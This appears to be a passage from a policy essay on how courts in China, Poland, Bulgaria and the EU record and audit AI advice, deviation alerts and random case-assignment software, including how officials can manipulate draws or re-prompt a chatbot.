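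Prosecutors in China recommend a sentence to the judge. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) used data from Shanghai's prosecutors to compare recommendations made with and without the AI's help. Judges accepted 75.8% of the AI-assisted recommendations and 65.6% of the others. The cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

The system learned from past verdicts, so it should be good at predicting what judges will accept, even if judges have been too harsh or have treated some people unfairly. Wu and Lin warn that it may reproduce past injustices in this way. A judge's acceptance of a prosecutor's recommendation therefore doesn't show that the AI gave the prosecutor better advice. Judges also use the system, so if a prosecutor copies a number from the software and the judge finds a similar number there, their agreement is very little evidence that the sentence is right.

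The two groups of cases may also have been different to begin with. Suppose that judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, and that the AI has no effect on these rates. If prosecutors used the AI mostly in simple cases, we could still see the same results.

| | Simple cases | Complicated cases | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (invented mix) | 86% | 14% | 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8% |
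| Without AI (invented mix) | 52% | 48% | 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6% |

That is a large difference in the mix of cases, so it may not explain the whole gap. A difference half as large would still explain half the gap. Simple cases also tend to finish sooner, so the same problem affects the finding about time.

Even if the AI caused the whole increase, the reason might be *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who had seen the AI's figure struggled to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a departure. They suggest that judges should form an opinion before looking at the AI's advice. This resembles the double reading that made mock jurors more forgiving of radiologists, though here the purpose is to improve the decision rather than to protect the decision-maker.

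Wu and Lin's second concern is that the system makes it easy to shift blame. If a sentence is wrong, people could blame the algorithm, the company that developed it, the prosecutor who used it or the judge who agreed. Zhang's statement that only judges bear responsibility would take this excuse away from judges, at least officially. It does much less to stop prosecutors, who may have chosen the number, from shifting blame.

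Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know anybody has used it. They can't challenge its methods, which the companies involved protect as trade secrets. A prosecutor can show a suspect the predicted sentence while negotiating a guilty plea. In an American federal court, the defense can at least dispute the facts behind the guideline range. A defense lawyer in Shanghai wouldn't know which similar cases the software had found, or whether somebody had entered a false fact about the client.

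According to Papagianneas, the software logs every step officials take in it and makes audio and video recordings of interrogations, judges' meetings and even meetings of the leaders' committee. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that "transparency" in Chinese courts means that supervisors can see what judges do, whereas in the US, Britain and Australia it is supposed to help the people in a case contest the decision. A defendant with a corrupt judge in Shanghai would depend on a supervisor to look at the recordings and object.

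### Could an alert expose a bribe?

There is still a reasonable case for deviation alerts. Someone who bribes a judge usually wants an unusual result, so the software may flag it. The judge then has to give a superior a false explanation that fits the case file, which is risky. Corruption was a serious problem when Chinese judges and leaders could settle cases with little scrutiny, and it harmed defendants and litigants. Consistent sentencing, which the US guidelines were also meant to produce, has some value in itself.

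Alerts might also reveal a court that favors local companies, but only if the software compares its rulings with those of courts elsewhere. If the software draws similar cases from the same court, past favoritism becomes the norm, and it will flag an honest judge who rules against a local company. A national ranking of cases, like Faxin's, should help as long as there is a guiding case close enough to the dispute.

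A recorded norm could even help a judge resist pressure. If a division chief asks for a favor, the judge can answer that the result would differ from every similar case and that the software would record the difference. This would work best if somebody outside the court received the software's alert. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, a supervision platform that Papagianneas studied can send warnings about sensitive cases to the next higher court, which can then take over supervision.

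The evidence for these benefits is thin. Luo gives no example of an alert that exposed a bribe or helped a judge refuse an order. The Supreme People's Court reports that 9 of its own staff and 995 local court staff faced punishment in 2025 for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement, but it does not say that alerts exposed any of them. Papagianneas based the accounts of the Yibin and Jiangxi platforms on the courts' own reports and stresses that the platforms' effects are unknown.

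One detail in the Jiangxi report suggests that lower judges don't feel much safer when a discussion is on the record. The province's platform lets them object in writing when a higher court changes or sends back their decisions, but they were reluctant to do so, and the higher judges disliked getting the objections. Papagianneas also cites other researchers' argument that constant surveillance will make Chinese judges more cautious and less willing to stray from the average decision.

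Appeal rates offer weak evidence in favor of the new systems. The Supreme People's Court says that regions that had tried its national platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the country as a whole. Those regions might have had fewer appeals anyway. People may also appeal less because they think they will lose, and Luo reports that appeals are becoming less meaningful now that decisions carry the authority of an algorithm.

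It would help if outsiders could run their own version of a deviation alert on published judgments. China put a huge number of judgments online after 2013, but the Supreme People's Court began to cut back in 2021, according to Papagianneas. Researchers found that many criminal and administrative cases had disappeared from the database, and a search now shows only the first 600 results. In 2025, courts closed 36 million cases and published about 11 million judgments, 13% more than they published the year before. A court could leave out the judgments that a journalist or lawyer would want to compare.

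### When the superior is the problem

Alerts sent to a leader with an improper aim might increase the number of improper decisions. In another invented example, judges in one court draft 100 judgments that depart from similar cases. Ninety are honest, five result from bribes, and five are favors a leader requested. Without alerts, all 100 go ahead.

Now suppose the software reports every departure to that leader, and assume generously that the leader catches all five bribes. But ten of the honest judgments would hurt a company the leader wants to protect, and the leader uses the alerts to make the judges change those rulings.

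| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that result from bribes | 5 | 0 |
| Favors for the leader | 5 | 5 |
| Honest judgments that the leader has changed to protect the company | 0 | 10 |
| Total improper decisions | 10 | 15 |
| Departures that go ahead | 100 | 85 |
| Share of those departures that are improper | 10% | 5.9% |

The record shows fewer departures than before, even though there are more improper decisions, because the ten changed judgments now count as agreement. If the leader had blocked only two honest judgments, the number of improper decisions would have fallen from ten to seven. So alerts help only if leaders stop more bribes and other abuses by judges than they commit themselves.

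Alerts can weaken a judge in this situation even if the leader never gives an explicit order. Before alerts, a leader who wanted to protect the company had to find out about the case and then persuade the judge. Now the alert brings the case to the leader's attention, and the judge has to defend the draft. The leader can say that the explanation isn't good enough, which sounds like ordinary quality control.

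A higher court that received the same alerts might notice a leader protecting one company. It would be less useful against an improper political instruction from above both courts.

### A register of officials who interfere

China has another record that is supposed to work in the opposite direction. In March 2015 the Communist Party and the government ordered court staff to record any official who interfered in a case. According to China's State Council, interference could include pleading for one side, asking a judge to meet a litigant privately, or using a meeting or circular to suggest how a case should end. The authorities would publicly name offenders, and the rules covered officials who retaliated against the staff who recorded them.

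The Supreme People's Court added its own measures that August. *Courts ordered to report interfering officials* (Cao, 2015) explains that they cover people in the Party, the government, the legislature, the military, prosecutors' offices and state-owned companies, including retired officials. Judges must record every outside communication about a particular case. *Official interference or leadership* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2015), a post on a blog about the court, notes that judges who don't do so face penalties. A companion set of measures deals with court staff who pry into their colleagues' cases.

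*领导干部干预司法活动、插手具体案件处理的记录、通报和责任追究规定*, issued by the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council, allows some political involvement in cases. Bodies that lead judicial work may find out about a case and coordinate how officials handle it, if their duties require this and they follow the proper procedure. They may not decide what evidence to accept, what the facts are or how the court should rule, so an instruction to convict someone would be improper under China's own rules. It is harder to say when a pointed question from a Party official at a coordination meeting becomes such an instruction.

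The best available figures are for 2021. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2022) states that court staff made reports on 112,000 occasions that year and entered 128,000 items of information, under the 2015 rules and related ones. Courts accepted about 33.5 million cases in 2021, so there were roughly four entries per 1,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court also said that courts at all levels had moved past "zero reports", which suggests that some had previously recorded nothing.

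The 128,000 entries cover more than improper interference. Staff had to report people who asked about a case as well as people who tried to influence it, and some of those questions were presumably innocent. The entries also came during a national campaign to discipline court staff, in which 3,066 people faced punishment for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement, 509 of them under criminal law. A court with no entries might have seemed to be hiding something, so some staff may have recorded trivial contacts to be safe.

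The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that reporting had become a habit. In its 2026 report, the court promised to strictly enforce the same rules but gave no number of entries, so outsiders can't tell whether the habit lasted.

A judge has good reasons not to record a superior's interference. Papagianneas cites research in which leaders avoided having even their lawful interventions registered. They could discourage a judge from making an entry because they had so much influence over the judge's career. An entry could also start a formal investigation that damaged everyone involved, including the judge.

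If *p* is the chance that somebody discovers an unrecorded intervention, *F* is the penalty for failing to record it and *R* is the harm the judge expects from recording it, the judge will be better off staying silent when

*p* × *F* < *R*

If the penalty for silence is 10 and the expected harm from making an entry is 2, to use invented figures, a judge is better off staying silent as long as the chance of discovery, *p*, is below 20%. A disciplinary campaign raises *p*, so entries should increase during the campaign and may fall again afterwards. Investigators rarely learn of a private remark unless the judge or the leader mentions it, so *p* is probably small in ordinary times.

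The unclear boundary between supervision and interference gives judges another reason to stay silent. A judge who records a leader's question might offend the leader for nothing, because the 2021 guidance may have allowed the question. An entry about a superior therefore depends on a judge having the courage to make it, whereas software issues deviation alerts about judges automatically.

Still, research that Papagianneas cites found that the duty to record made leaders more reluctant to intervene, because a record could ruin their prospects of promotion. The same research found that the reforms as a whole made judges more independent and reduced opportunities for corruption. The recording duty wasn't the only cause, because judges' lifelong responsibility for their decisions also gave them a strong reason to resist leaders, and Xi Jinping's government was pressing local institutions to follow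 central rules.

The Jiangxi and Yibin platforms are also designed to record what leaders do automatically. In Yibin, when the software flags a sensitive case, the leader must respond by choosing from a list of permitted measures. The platform records the choice, the leader's reasons and the result, and it also records when a leader ignores the warning. This is an improvement on asking judges to report their superiors, and it should make it harder for a leader to claim later that the judge acted alone.

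The platform records only what leaders do on it. The Yibin court banned leaders from giving judges spoken instructions, which it called a hidden form of the old approval system, but the 2021 national guidance does not explicitly ban them. If a division chief asks a judge in the corridor for a particular result, the platform will have no record of the request unless the judge enters one. If the judge obeys and the result is unusual, the deviation alert will be about the judge rather than the chief.

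## How court presidents bypass case-assignment software in Eastern Europe

If a court's judges tend to see a type of case differently, a court president who wants a particular result can assign the case to a judge who is likely to reach it anyway, and may not need to ask for it. The judge may then decide honestly and never know why they got the case. A reviewer who studied the judge's decision would find nothing wrong with it, because the improper decision was the assignment.

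Several countries try to prevent this by having software assign cases at random. Bulgaria's *Judiciary System Act* requires courts to do so in the order cases arrive. The order matters because a court might otherwise hold a case back until most judges other than the one it wanted were on leave.

The software selects a judge and gives no advice about who should win. Its output is still worth comparing with a bail tool's recommendation, because a court president can change the result and the system can store both the original draw and the change. A change should be easier to interpret than a bail override. A bail judge may know something about the defendant that the tool left out, whereas nobody running a fair draw should have a reason to prefer one judge. Exceptions, such as illness or a judge being related to one of the parties, are fairly easy to check.

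### How Poland's system works

Poland's Random Case Allocation System (SLPS) has assigned cases in the ordinary civil and criminal courts since January 2018. Before that, court presidents and heads of department usually chose the judge. For *Digitalising Justice*, a background study for the EU's human rights agency, Wachowiec and Kalisz (2025) interviewed two judges, a lawyer and two technical experts about the change.

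Court staff enter the type of case and each judge's workload and absences. The software then draws a judge using these details and the court's own distribution rules. The chance of getting a particular judge therefore depends partly on what staff enter, and one expert who had worked on the system warned that someone could exploit mistakes in the data to manipulate the draw. In 2021, the system accidentally misassigned cases, apparently in only one court, because it had wrongly classified some judges as new.

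If the software fails, a court can assign cases by hand. One judge said it was unclear how to do this, because the old assignment rules are no longer formally in use. A reviewer who found a manual assignment might therefore struggle to tell whether it broke the rules. Wachowiec and Kalisz give no figure for how often courts assign cases by hand.

The parties can get a report on the draw through an online portal, although many don't know how. Chinese litigants learn less than this about a deviation alert. But one IT expert called a single draw "completely unverifiable, unauditable", because nobody can repeat it to check that it was fair.

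Lawyers instead look for patterns in how cases are assigned. The lawyer in the study would become suspicious if the same judge were assigned five to eight of one client's 30 similar cases. According to the Moje Państwo Foundation (2021), a Polish transparency group, the media have described similar repeat assignments in politically sensitive trials of the same person.

Five cases out of 30 going to one judge would be weak evidence, though. In a court with ten judges who are equally likely to get each case, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will get five or more. The chance that at least one will get eight or more is only about 8%. Repeats will be even more common in smaller courts. One judge with management duties had heard that the system only starts to even out workloads at around 500 cases, and that judge's department gets about 100 a year.

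### Ways round the log

Suppose a court has 20 judges, four of whom would probably favor a certain company. A random draw gives the company a 20% chance of getting one of them. The court's president can raise that chance in several ways.

| What the president does | Chance of a favorable judge | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one honest draw | 20% | |
| Draws up to three times and stops at a favorable judge | 49% | The discarded draws |
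| Falsely marks 10 of the other 16 judges as absent | 40% | The judges' real leave records |
| Changes workload settings so that each favorable judge is twice as likely to get the case as any other judge | 33% | The settings before and after the change |
| Takes the case away from an unfavorable judge and draws again from the other 19 | 37% | The decision to remove the first judge |
| Picks the judge by hand | 100% | The manual assignment |

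Picking a judge by hand is the only way a court president can be certain of getting a particular judge, but it is also the easiest to spot. The other methods are repeating the draw, changing the software's settings and marking judges absent. These all end with a real draw, so a report on that draw would look normal. To catch them, the system has to keep discarded draws and old settings, and someone has to compare the recorded absences with what the judges were doing that day.

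### The Sofia City Court affair

In 2014 Sofia City Court in Bulgaria had to choose a judge for the insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank. The Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the country's courts, looked into how the court made the choice. According to *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, a report by the national news agency BTA, the council had never received the record of the first selection. The court blamed its internet connection, but the council found no evidence of a connection problem.

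The record of a first draw could be missing because someone repeated the draw until they liked the result, or because someone forgot to send a file, so the gap doesn't prove manipulation. But a court can easily get round the log if it can lose the record of an unwanted draw.

That December, 15 of the court's 122 judges called on its president, Vladimira Yaneva, and her deputies to resign. According to Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, they blamed both the court and the council for the doubts about random assignment. BTA's *Fifteen Judges from Sofia City Court Demand Leaders' Resignation* also mentions reports of irregularities in a bankruptcy case involving the drinks distributor Belvedere, which became public after the French ambassador gave a television interview. The Bulgarian Judges Association wanted the council to replace the assignment software, LawChoice, immediately.

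The strongest evidence concerned jurors, who sit alongside professional judges in serious criminal trials in Bulgaria. The software was supposed to choose them at random too. Bivol, an investigative news site, found that one juror had sat in 24 of the 27 cases heard by a deputy president who headed the criminal department. It calculated the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

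The exact odds depend on how many jurors were available, but the conclusion barely changes. Even if there were only ten jurors and every case needed two, the chance that any of the ten would sit in at least 24 of 27 cases would be about one in 4 trillion. A report by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed Bivol's finding. Bivol needed only a list of cases and the people assigned to them, not the source code.

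An official who wanted guilty verdicts might keep choosing a compliant juror, but a busy court might also keep calling someone who was always free, so the count doesn't establish a motive. Either way, the court was not choosing jurors at random as the law required, and a defendant could reasonably doubt that the trial was fair.

### A council that was slow to act

The Supreme Judicial Council had the records and the authority to act on them. But the Bulgarian Judges Association complained that the council's report on the court did not clearly identify who was responsible, according to BTA's *Union of Judges Demands More Detailed Check of Sofia City Court Performance*. The Sofia Globe reports that Yaneva resigned as the court's head in February 2015 after being suspended. Her resignation came amid a separate row over eavesdropping, so it is not good evidence that anyone faced consequences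 for how the court assigned cases.

In 2015 the European Commission recommended that Bulgaria make its case-assignment system more secure and rigorously investigate every suspicion of tampering. A year later the Commission still found "a lack of follow-up to concerns about potential manipulation" (European Commission 2016, quoted in Novinite's *EU's 2016 Report on Bulgaria*).

BILI, a Bulgarian legal nonprofit, made only a few visits to inspect the system, covering three courts, including Sofia City Court. Its *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* concludes that someone could manipulate the Sofia court's software without leaving a trace and that the parties could not check the draw. The inspections caused an argument inside the Supreme Judicial Council, partly over how it had selected the nonprofits. BILI reports that the council then gave future checks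 to one of its own committees.

Bulgaria later moved to a centralized system, which should make it harder for a single court to lose a record but also created a new weakness. In April 2020 Sofia prosecutors opened an investigation after an audit found several high-risk security flaws. *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding* (Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria, 2020) says that a user with access to one court could assign cases in another. A dishonest employee in a small town might therefore have been able to choose the judge for a major case in the capital. The system's logs were of some use, since the auditors found suspicious activity from certain internet addresses in them.

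Information Services, which develops Bulgaria's court case-management system, says in *Over 2.4 million cases and 8.7 million court documents have been generated* that it added functions to the random-assignment module in 2025 that make the choice of judges more transparent. The company is describing its own product, so its statement is not a substitute for another audit.

It also seems to have remained unclear what a Bulgarian court should do when it suspects that a case was improperly assigned. In January 2024, Sofia City Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to resolve doubts about the assignment of a criminal case that the head of a court had already assigned (*Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski gradski sad (Bulgaria)*, 2024).

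### What Poland had to publish

The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish campaign group also known as ePaństwo, asked the Ministry of Justice for the SLPS case-assignment algorithm and went to court when it didn't get it. Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022) explains that the foundation relied partly on the right to a fair trial, since the algorithm determines who judges a case. A Warsaw court dismissed the claim in September 2018.

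The foundation won on appeal in 2021, after four years of trying. The Supreme Administrative Court treated a step-by-step description of the algorithm, in words or as a diagram, as public information, and the ministry had to disclose it. *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, an analysis from DELab at the University of Warsaw, notes that the ruling left the limits of the right to such information unclear.

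The source code of the case-assignment software has stayed secret. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* describes why a court refused to release it. The court considered the code a technical tool that contains no message about public matters, and said that copyright protected it. It also feared that outsiders could use the code to interfere with draws.

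That last fear is reasonable if the software generates its random numbers badly, because someone with the code might be able to predict the next judge. But a well-designed draw stays unpredictable even when everyone can read the code. The ministry could, for example, use a number from a public lottery held after the court had registered the case and fixed the list of available judges. Anyone could then rerun the draw and check the result.

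A description of the algorithm explains how the software should work, but not whether the ministry is running the program it described or whether a judge marked as absent was really away. This may be why people Wachowiec and Kalisz interviewed years after the ruling still called the algorithm undisclosed.

The court that refused to release the code thought auditors, such as Poland's state audit office, could examine it. But Wachowiec and Kalisz report that the office audits the ministry only irregularly, and that Poland has no systematic oversight of digital tools in its courts.

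### Removing a judge before the draw

Even perfect software would not protect a case if a court could take it from the first judge and draw again. In Rowicz, a case before the EU's Court of Justice, the governing body of a Warsaw court had released a judge from cases she already had, and the assignment software, SLPS, had drawn a replacement. The Polish court that referred the case said the release was arbitrary and did not meet the legal criteria.

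EU Law Radar's commentary *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a random draw after a judge is improperly removed "launders the irregularity". The new judge is chosen by a real draw, so the assignment looks random.

An adviser to the EU court, Advocate General Spielmann, took a similar view of the removal in March 2026. In his opinion, EU law doesn't let a court's governing body take cases from a judge, even with the judge's consent, under rules that set no criteria and require no reasons. He didn't object to random assignment by software as long as safeguards prevented arbitrary use and interference. He would therefore require reasons for the removal, which is the step that matters most here because a report on the second draw can't explain why the court needed one.

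Spielmann did not think the removed judge needed a separate right to challenge the decision, as long as the court hearing the case could review it. In Poland, it has been doubtful whether the parties could get such a review. The lawyer whom Wachowiec and Kalisz interviewed said the parties had no way to challenge an assignment, while a judge thought they could do so on appeal. An earlier CJEU case, *S. (Zmiana składu sądu)* (2024), concerned a Polish provision that prohibited raising breaches of the assignment rules on appeal.

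The EU court ruled in Rowicz on October 15, 2026, and accepted the new judge. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the court considered the tribunal independent and impartial even if the judge concerned could not challenge the reassignment. According to the newspaper, the ruling was about a judge released at her own request, which is very different from the arbitrary release the Polish court had described.

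An improper removal is less likely when a judge asks to give up a case, but a court president could still pressure the judge to ask. The EU court also said that SLPS should operate on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorized interference. A ministry could publish clear rules without publishing its source code, so the argument over secrecy may continue.

### Choosing two judges out of three

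Poland has since made it lawful for court officials to choose some of the judges who hear a case. Under an ordinance of September 30, 2025, the SLPS software randomly draws only one member of a three-judge panel, the reporting judge, who leads the case. The head of the department chooses the other two, following a procedure set by the court's president. The headline of Brussels Signal's *Polish government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) overstates the change, since the software still draws one of the three judges.

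But two judges can outvote the third. In the invented court with 20 judges, four of whom favor the company, drawing all three panel members at random gives the company a majority about 9% of the time. A department head who could freely put two of those four on the panel would give it a majority every time. A strict procedure, such as a fixed rota, would leave the head much less room to choose.

The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, defended the change by attacking the old system. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports him saying that judges had nicknamed it "ziobrolotek", a pun on a Polish lottery and the name of Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it. Citing IT specialists, he said one person in the ministry had been able to determine which judge got which case. If he is right, no court's own log could be trusted to reveal the worst manipulation, because it happened in the ministry.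 But letting department heads choose judges doesn't solve that problem, because the ministry's software still draws the reporting judge. Now an official inside the court can influence the result as well.

The change also makes improper choices harder to find. When SLPS was supposed to draw all three judges, a hand-picked panel was an override, and a reviewer could ask for the reason. Hand-picking judges is now normal procedure, much as detention became the recommended outcome for more people when ICE rewrote its tool. A reviewer could still check whether a department head keeps choosing the same two judges for one company's cases, but only if the court recorded who chose them and let someone outside the court see the names.

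## What the EU AI Act and public-records laws require to be kept

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others, which it classes as "high-risk". The high-risk uses include some court tools, but probably not software that assigns cases to judges, such as Poland's. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats assigning cases by judges' specialties, workloads and holidays as office work that doesn't affect individual cases.

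The Sofia City Court affair is a good reason to doubt that. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly by its independent expert on judges and lawyers, warns that an assignment algorithm could send cases against the government to pro-government judges. It also mentions concerns that Poland's software gave 56 cases to one judge in a single draw, and few or none to others.

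### Which court tools count

The high-risk class covers AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission gives examples of systems that fall inside and outside the class.

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or part of one | Yes |
| Picks precedents by analyzing the facts of the case | Yes |
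| Suggests text for a decision based on how similar cases ended | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword | No |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialty | No |
| Checks a finished draft for facts the judge overlooked | No, if it doesn't suggest what to conclude from them |

Deviation alerts like those in Chinese courts would be hard to classify under the Act. It exempts software that detects departures from earlier decisions, as long as the software isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption would probably cover an alert that only an auditor sees, months after the judgment, but probably not one that proposes a "correction" to a draft, because that alert is meant to change the result.

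Many of the American tools described so far might not count as AI under the EU AI Act, which defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations. A checklist whose points people set in advance doesn't obviously infer anything, so a European court might be able to adopt one like Kentucky's without taking on the duties below.

### What the logs must contain

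The Act's logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out in full, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people notice when a system has become risky or changed substantially, help its maker monitor it after sale, and help the organization using it monitor how it runs. These purposes all concern whether the product works, not whether officials behave properly. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the rule doesn't require any specific fields.

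The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Logs for these systems must show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for court tools.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. So the Act protects an official's power to override the advice, but it doesn't require anyone to record an ordinary override or the reason for it.

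A system's log may still store the recommendation, and the judgment will show what the judge decided. A researcher with both could identify the overrides, much as researchers did with New York's bail data. The judge's reason for an override would be missing unless the judgment included it.

The log may also have been deleted by the time anyone needs it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a judge takes a bribe in January and a witness goes to the police a year later, the court may have lawfully deleted the log in July. By contrast, the judge who ruled against ICE's New York office relied on more than six years of data.

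### The rules start in December 2027 at the earliest

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for court tools to December 2, 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The amendment did not change what Articles 12, 14 and 26 require.

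Systems already in use on that date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court that installs a judgment-drafting tool in 2027 could have almost three years before the logging rule applies to the tool.

The amendment might help reviewers in two ways. It lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, go through the regulator that enforces the Act to request information kept under it. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply the logging and oversight articles, and these could recommend recording overrides.

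### A right to an explanation, mainly for agreement

According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, the Act also lets people ask an organization to explain a decision that it made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and that seriously affects them. The organization must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

That wording seems to apply more clearly to an official who follows the advice than to one who rejects it. If an AI recommends releasing a man and the judge jails him, the court could argue that the decision wasn't based on the AI's output. This is nearly the opposite of New Jersey's rule, which requires judges to explain departures from the advice.

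AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the Article 86 right to an explanation matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already give people one. Data protection law mostly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so Article 86 should matter more when a human makes the final decision.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet.

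### Judges' reasons need not mention the AI

European judges have a separate duty to give reasons, because the right to a fair trial includes a right to a reasoned judgment. The European Court of Human Rights expects judges to address the arguments that could decide a case, but not every argument. A judge can sometimes just endorse a lower court's reasoning.

This minimum doesn't require judges to mention AI advice. If a defense lawyer argued that the AI had misread a decisive fact, the judge would probably have to respond, but the lawyer would first have to know about the advice. Article 26 should help once it applies, because it will require organizations to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

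Countries differ on whether judges should disclose their use of AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, written for an Australian state, compares guidelines from several of them. Colombia requires courts to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tools they used and how. New Zealand doesn't require judges to disclose chatbot use. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their research or preparatory work, and the guidelines there treat AI the same way.

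Draft guidelines from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, would have judges quote and cite any text written by a chatbot. This would show readers the advice a judge accepted, but not the advice the judge rejected.

Satterthwaite repeats a UNESCO warning that if courts come to accept AI recommendations uncritically, judges may start explaining why they didn't follow the system instead of why their decision is right. Suppose an AI recommends two years in prison and the judge imposes three. If the judge writes only that the software failed to consider the victim's injuries, that might satisfy an auditor, but the defendant still wouldn't know why three years was the right sentence.

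The same report warns that judges who depart from a recommendation may face reprisals. A detailed record of overrides would make those judges easier to find. Satterthwaite wants the judiciary, not the government, to be responsible for adopting any technology that might affect judges' decisions. If the judiciary also controlled the records, ministers would find it harder to use them against judges. But judges may be reluctant to expose each other, as Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council seemed to be.

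### Canada asks about overrides

Canada comes closer to requiring a record of overrides. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that a human must make the final decision when Canada's federal agencies use high-risk AI. Before using an automated decision system, an agency must also complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The agency must answer whether people can override the system's decisions and whether it has a process for logging overrides.

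An agency can answer "no" and still use the system, though it gets fewer points for its safeguards. The question covers only whether overrides are logged, not the reasons for them. The assessment applies to federal agencies, not to judges deciding cases. But agencies publish their answers, so a journalist can see which ones claim to keep a log and request it.

### How much should a record cover?

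Cobbe and colleagues argue for *reviewability*, which means keeping records of the whole decision process instead of just the algorithm. The records would cover why an agency commissioned a system, how the developers trained and tested it, what officials did with its output and what happened to people afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues think organizations often leave out the human parts of this process because nobody realizes they matter.

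They also warn that an incomplete record can lead reviewers to look for a problem in the wrong place. At ICE's New York office, for example, someone who saw only the recent overrides would have concluded, correctly, that officers were following the tool. To understand why releases had fallen sharply, that person would also have needed the tool's earlier versions and the decisions officers made while using them.

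But recording everything threatens people's privacy, and an agency can hide an embarrassing fact in thousands of pages. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend deciding who is likely to review the decisions and keeping what those people need. An appeal court and a bribery investigator, for instance, would need different records.

Green studied 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, by making faulty tools seem safe and letting agencies and vendors blame front-line officials when the tools go wrong.

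An advice record could make this worse. ICE cited its overrides in court as evidence that officials were using their own judgment. A record that names the officer who accepted a bad recommendation could also give the vendor someone to blame.

Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, instead of relying on individual officials to oversee it. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification.

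This is a strong objection to treating the power to override as a safeguard in itself, as Article 14 comes close to doing, but a much weaker one to keeping records. Nobody could produce the evidence he wants without knowing what officials did with the advice, and the finding that most bail judges' overrides did harm relied on that kind of data. The Dane County trial also gives some reason to think he is too pessimistic, since following the tool automatically there would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge.

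### Reasons for agreeing

Another proposal would make officials explain why they agree with the advice as well as why they disagree, as the federal judge John Gleeson wanted for US sentencing. This would remove some of the pressure to follow the tool.

Let *b* be how much better an official thinks an override would be, measured in minutes of work the official would do to get it. If explaining an override takes *t*(override) minutes and explaining agreement takes *t*(agree), the official overrides when

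*b* > *t*(override) − *t*(agree)

Suppose an official must spend 20 minutes explaining an override but no time explaining agreement. The official will then follow the tool whenever a disagreement seems worth less than 20 minutes of work. If explaining agreement also takes 20 minutes, the official no longer has this reason to favor the tool. But an official who is allowed to write only "I agree with the recommendation", which takes a minute, still saves 19 minutes by agreeing. Requiring both explanations therefore works only if a reviewer rejects empty ones for either choice.

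Requiring officials to explain every decision would also take much more time. If they override the AI in 200 of 1,000 decisions and each explanation takes 20 minutes, explaining only the overrides takes about 67 hours and explaining every decision takes about 333. Harris County's hearing officers spent a minute or two on each person, so this requirement would have changed their job completely. It seems more realistic for prison sentences, where judges already have to give some reasons.

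### Asking a chatbot until the answer suits

A scoring tool normally gives one recommendation per case, but officials can ask a chatbot the same question as many times as they like and change the wording each time.

Suppose a judge has taken a bribe to keep a thief out of prison. The judge describes the case to a chatbot, which suggests 18 months in prison. The judge asks again without mentioning the man's earlier convictions, and the chatbot suggests probation. If the court keeps only the last answer, its record makes an improper override look like agreement with the AI. The judge could not have hidden the override so easily under a points system.

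Even without changing the facts, asking often enough may work. If each attempt has a chance *q* of producing the answer the judge wants, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

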